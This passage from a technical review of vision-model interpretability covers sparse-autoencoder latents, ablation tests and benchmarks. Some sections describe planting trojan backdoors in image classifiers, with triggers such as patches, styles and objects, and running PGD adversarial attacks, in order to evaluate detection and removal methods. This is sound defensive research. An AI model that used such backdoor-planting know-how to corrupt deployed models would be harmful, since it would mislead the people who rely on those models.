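The choice of activations limited the result too. Some layers of GoogLeNet have parallel branches with filters of different sizes, and Gorton trained the SAE for the curve layer on only one branch. In a later experiment on the whole layer, many features were spread across branches. Even the latent most concentrated on the original branch had only about 80% of its weight there.

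Researchers have mostly used photographs to interpret latents in vision transformers. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) shows latents for ripples, V shapes, hands and watermarks, and also shows the most active patches where whole images are hard to interpret. Joseph and colleagues found CLIP latents whose top images shared blond hair, a land or water background, or written text, while the top images of the network's own units mixed unrelated things. Flovik repeated the analysis of church and dog latents on a vision transformer, and heat maps for the latents highlighted the church building and the dog. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the heat maps and the top images both derive from the same latent's activations.

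*Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) used optimised images to study SAE latents in a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise in steps. For one latent, the optimised images clearly showed a human figure across different random seeds and at two of the three steps where the latent was most active. The dataset examples also contained human figures. But strengthening the latent during generation mostly produced uniform grey-blue images, which did not help explain its function.

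### Aircraft parts that the classifier barely uses

In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, Sharma (2026) tested latents with recognisable top images more systematically. The classifier was ConvNeXt-Tiny, a convolutional network that classified aircraft into 70 families with 92.2% accuracy. Sharma trained an SAE with 8,192 latents on the network's last stage and selected eight latents with clear themes, such as landing gear, fuselage windows and the struts between a biplane's wings.

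For each latent, Sharma took the 50 patches that activated it most and either blurred the patch in the photograph or set the latent to zero inside the network. The table gives averages for the eight latents. The margin is the correct class's logit minus the highest other logit.

| Intervention | Margin drop, selected | Margin drop, random | Predictions changed, selected | Predictions changed, random |
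|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur one patch | 0.623 | 0.110 | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Blur 3 by 3 patches | 4.909 | 1.106 | 22.0% | 4.5% |
| Zero the latent at one position | 0.007 | 0.000 | 0% | 0% |
| Zero the latent everywhere | 0.113 | 0.001 | 0% | 0% |

The latents mark parts of the image that matter to the classifier, but the comparison with random regions probably overstates how much they matter. Sharma cropped each photograph to a rectangle around the aircraft, so a random region may contain mostly sky. If the region is near the edge, the image boundary also cuts off part of the 3 by 3 block. Blurring a different part of the aircraft would be a stricter control.

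Zeroing a latent at one position was almost certain to have little effect, because the classifier averages the last stage over 49 positions and so shrinks the change to a forty-ninth. Zeroing the latent at every position avoids this problem, but it still lowered the margin by only 0.113 relative to a run with the unedited SAE reconstruction. The random latents are a weak control, since most of them are probably inactive on any given image.

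One latent responded mainly to flap track fairings, the housings under an aircraft's wings. Blurring the wider region around its patches changed 54% of predictions, the most for any latent, but zeroing the latent everywhere left the average margin unchanged to three decimal places. Anyone who relied only on the top images and the blurring would have greatly overestimated how much the network depends on this latent.

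### Tests with a known answer

Researchers can check their methods against a known answer by planting a failure in a network. For example, they can train a network to have a trojan, or backdoor, so that a certain trigger causes a certain wrong output. *What Do You See?* (2020) used 36 trojaned networks to evaluate seven explanation methods.

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 trojans in a ResNet-50. Four were triggered by a small patch, four by a visual style applied to the whole image, and four by an object that occurs naturally in photographs. For example, the network learned to label images containing a fork as cicadas. They then applied nine methods that produce images meant to reveal the triggers. For each method, 100 people tried to pick the right trigger from eight options, so guessing would score 12.5%.

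The best method scored 49%. The strongest group consisted of:

- two methods that use an image generator to make adversarial patches;
- SNAFUE, which looks for natural images that affect the network as such patches do;
- one version of feature visualisation, applied to the output unit of the trojan's target class.

Another version of feature visualisation, which optimises spatial frequencies, and TABOR, a method for reconstructing triggers, were among the worst methods. Visualising hidden units that raised the target class's output helped people less than visualising the class's output unit. No method reliably revealed the styles.

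People did best when they saw the images from all nine methods, but not significantly better than with the best single method. Shared errors may partly explain this, since most of these methods optimise images for the same target class. Casper and colleagues also tested 16 methods that highlight the important parts of an image, using images that contained the trigger. Only one, which covers parts of the image in turn, consistently located the trigger better than a simple edge detector.

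A later competition used the same network, which also contained four secret trojans with natural objects as triggers. Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*, report how many of these each entry identified:

| Method | How it searches | Triggers found |
|---|---|---|
| TextCAVs | Ranks words by how strongly the target class responds to them | 4 of 4 |
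| RFLA-Gen2 | Trains an image generator to make adversarial patches | 4 of 4 |
| Prototype Generation | Optimises varied images for the target class | 3 of 4 |
| FEUD | Reconstructs the trigger, then describes and redraws it | 3 of 4 |
| SNAFUE | Searches natural images | 1 of 4 |

RFLA-Gen2 also beat the 49% record on the original trojans. Styles remained difficult to identify.

### Do planted failures resemble natural ones?

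Both methods that found all four secret triggers compared the trojaned network with a clean one. TextCAVs, for example, looked for words that affected the trojaned network more than they affected an ordinary ImageNet classifier. This works for a planted failure, but a natural weakness may be present in every available network. Casper and colleagues also warn that trojans tend to be unusually strong associations, which may make them easier to find than natural weaknesses. The natural-object trojans are probably the most realistic. The original four worked on 31% to 43% of images, compared with 82% to 100% for patches and styles.

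Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, compared planted failures with ordinary attacks inside the same networks. They averaged the difference between activations with and without the trigger to obtain a direction, scaled it to length 1 as $\hat r$, and removed it from the weights $W$ that write to the network's main stream of activations:

$$W_{\text{new}} = W - \hat r\,\hat r^\top W.$$

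Across 33 networks, this reduced the trojans' average success rate from 97.7% to 6.7%, while clean accuracy fell only from 82.8% to 82.0%. Using a random direction would probably have had little effect, so the result is strong evidence that the planted failures depend on these directions.

They then ran untargeted PGD on clean images with an L-infinity budget of 8/255. If the attacks on CIFAR-100 were spread evenly over the wrong classes, about 1% would reach the trojan's target class. In models trojaned with a trigger that blends a fixed pattern into the image, 0.2% did. In models trojaned with WaNet, which warps the image almost invisibly, 1.9% to 4.1% did, depending on how many training images carried the trigger. When these attacks reached the target class, the activations had moved along the trojan's direction in the middle layers. When the trigger was a visible patch, the activations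 moved along that direction only in the final layers, where the similarity is probably due to the attack and the trojan producing the same prediction.

Ordinary attacks can therefore exploit a planted weakness if the trigger is subtle, but they usually fool the network in another way. Casper and colleagues describe the benchmark as a useful basic test, but a method that passes it by reliably finding trojans may still miss the weaknesses that PGD exploits.

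A newer benchmark is more varied but less informative about a network's internals. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) presents 130 models that depend on an irrelevant attribute, such as a beach behind a bird. Each model combines an object detector with an attribute detector and lowers its score when the attribute is missing. An AI agent proposes an attribute, generates images with and without it, and revises its hypothesis if the scores don't differ as expected. This revision step improved the agent's results. The benchmark can test whether the agent correctly describes a model's behaviour, but not whether an explanation of a network's layers is correct, because the dependence comes from joining two separate detectors.

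### A clear picture, but no effect

The flap fairing latent, for example, has a clear picture, but ablating it has no effect. The network may not use the latent's direction, or other latents may carry the same information. Sharma favours the explanation that the evidence is distributed, and suggests ablating groups of related latents.

To find out, a researcher could rank the other latents by how often they are active on the same patches, then zero the top 5, 20 and 80 along with the original one. As a control, the researcher could zero groups of latents that respond to other parts of the aircraft and have the same total activation. If the margin falls much faster for the fairing group, the network uses information about fairings but spreads it over many latents. If both groups have the same effect, the blurring probably had its effect by removing something nearby, such as the wing.

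The picture could also be misleading, especially if it is an optimised image, because GoogLeNet processes such images differently from photographs in most of its layers. Photographs with the fairings edited out and the wing left intact would help check the name.

### A latent that changes under attack but does not matter

If an attack makes the feather latent much more active, but restoring the latent's clean value leaves the dog's margin at −4, the increase may be a side effect, or the attack may have another route that is enough by itself. Karayalçin and colleagues found a similar pattern when they ran PGD on images that contained a trojan's trigger. In the later layers, the activations moved strongly against the trojan's direction whether or not the image regained its original label. This movement may have helped change the prediction from the trojan's target class, but it did not determine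 which class replaced it.

To distinguish a side effect from one of several routes, a researcher can attack the image again while holding the latent near its clean value. Let $M$ be the margin and $a_j$ the latent's activation. The new attack minimises

$$M(x+\delta) + \mu\,\big(a_j(x+\delta)-a_j(x)\big)^2, \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon,$$

where $\mu$ sets the cost of changing the latent. If the attack still succeeds with the same budget, attacks on this image don't need the latent. The researcher should then patch the original attack's value of the latent into the clean run. If that causes the error, the latent is one of several routes. If it doesn't, the latent's change was probably a side effect, or at most harmful in combination with other changes.

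Any restriction makes an attack harder, so an attack that needs a somewhat larger budget when the latent is held fixed would not prove that the latent matters. The researcher would need to repeat the attack while holding fixed other latents that the original attack changed by similar amounts, then compare the budgets.

### An effective ablation that nobody can interpret

In the opposite case, restoring one latent raises the margin from −4 to +3, but the latent's top images have nothing obvious in common. The latent may mix several features, or it may represent one pattern that people can't see. The second is possible because the direction for an invisible WaNet trigger has a single known function that ordinary photographs would hardly reveal. The theory of non-robust features predicts natural examples too.

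A researcher could optimise small perturbations that activate the latent while changing the others as little as possible, then add them to hundreds of unrelated photographs. If the perturbations consistently raise the ostrich logit, the latent has a stable function even though it has no name. If they raise different classes on different photographs, the latent more likely mixes several features, and a larger SAE might separate them. Perturbations of the same size that activate other latents would be the control.

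Testing the same perturbations on separately trained networks would show whether the weakness is shared or specific to one network, like Nakkiran's bugs. Either way, the ablation has located part of the failure, even though that part has no name.

### Two dictionaries, two explanations

SAEs trained with different seeds or penalties often divide the same activations differently, which may partly explain the dispute over whether robust networks contain less superposition. In a small example from Gorton, one GoogLeNet unit responds to curves in two very different orientations, and an SAE split its activity mainly into a left-curve latent, a right-curve latent and a double-curve latent. In SAEs with a stronger sparsity penalty, the maximum activation of the double-curve latent fell, while the maximums of the other two rose. This fits Gorton's suspicion that the double-curve latent was an error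 of the SAE. But a stronger penalty changes only the SAE, so this result can't show which description matches the network.

Suppose two dictionaries attribute the same adversarial failure to different latents, and restoring either set corrects the error. Let $d_1$ and $d_2$ be the changes that these two repairs make to the layer's activation. One can split $d_1$ into a part along $d_2$ and a remainder:

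$$d_1 = \frac{d_1^\top d_2}{\|d_2\|_2^2}\,d_2 + d_\perp.$$

The researcher adds the part along $d_2$ and the perpendicular part, $d_\perp$, separately to the attacked activation. If the part along $d_2$ produces nearly all the recovery, the dictionaries describe the same shift in different terms. If $d_\perp$ corrects the error by itself, there are at least two ways to undo the attack at this layer, and each dictionary may have captured only one.

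The explanations can differ in important ways even if the shift is the same. Suppose one dictionary attributes an error to a double-curve latent and another attributes it to separate left-curve and right-curve latents. Restoring the left-curve and right-curve latents one at a time would show whether this difference matters. If each undoes about 35% of the damage in every attack, the double-curve description loses little. If the left-curve latent undoes 65% and the right-curve latent 5%, the double-curve latent combines a major cause of the error with something that contributes little to it.
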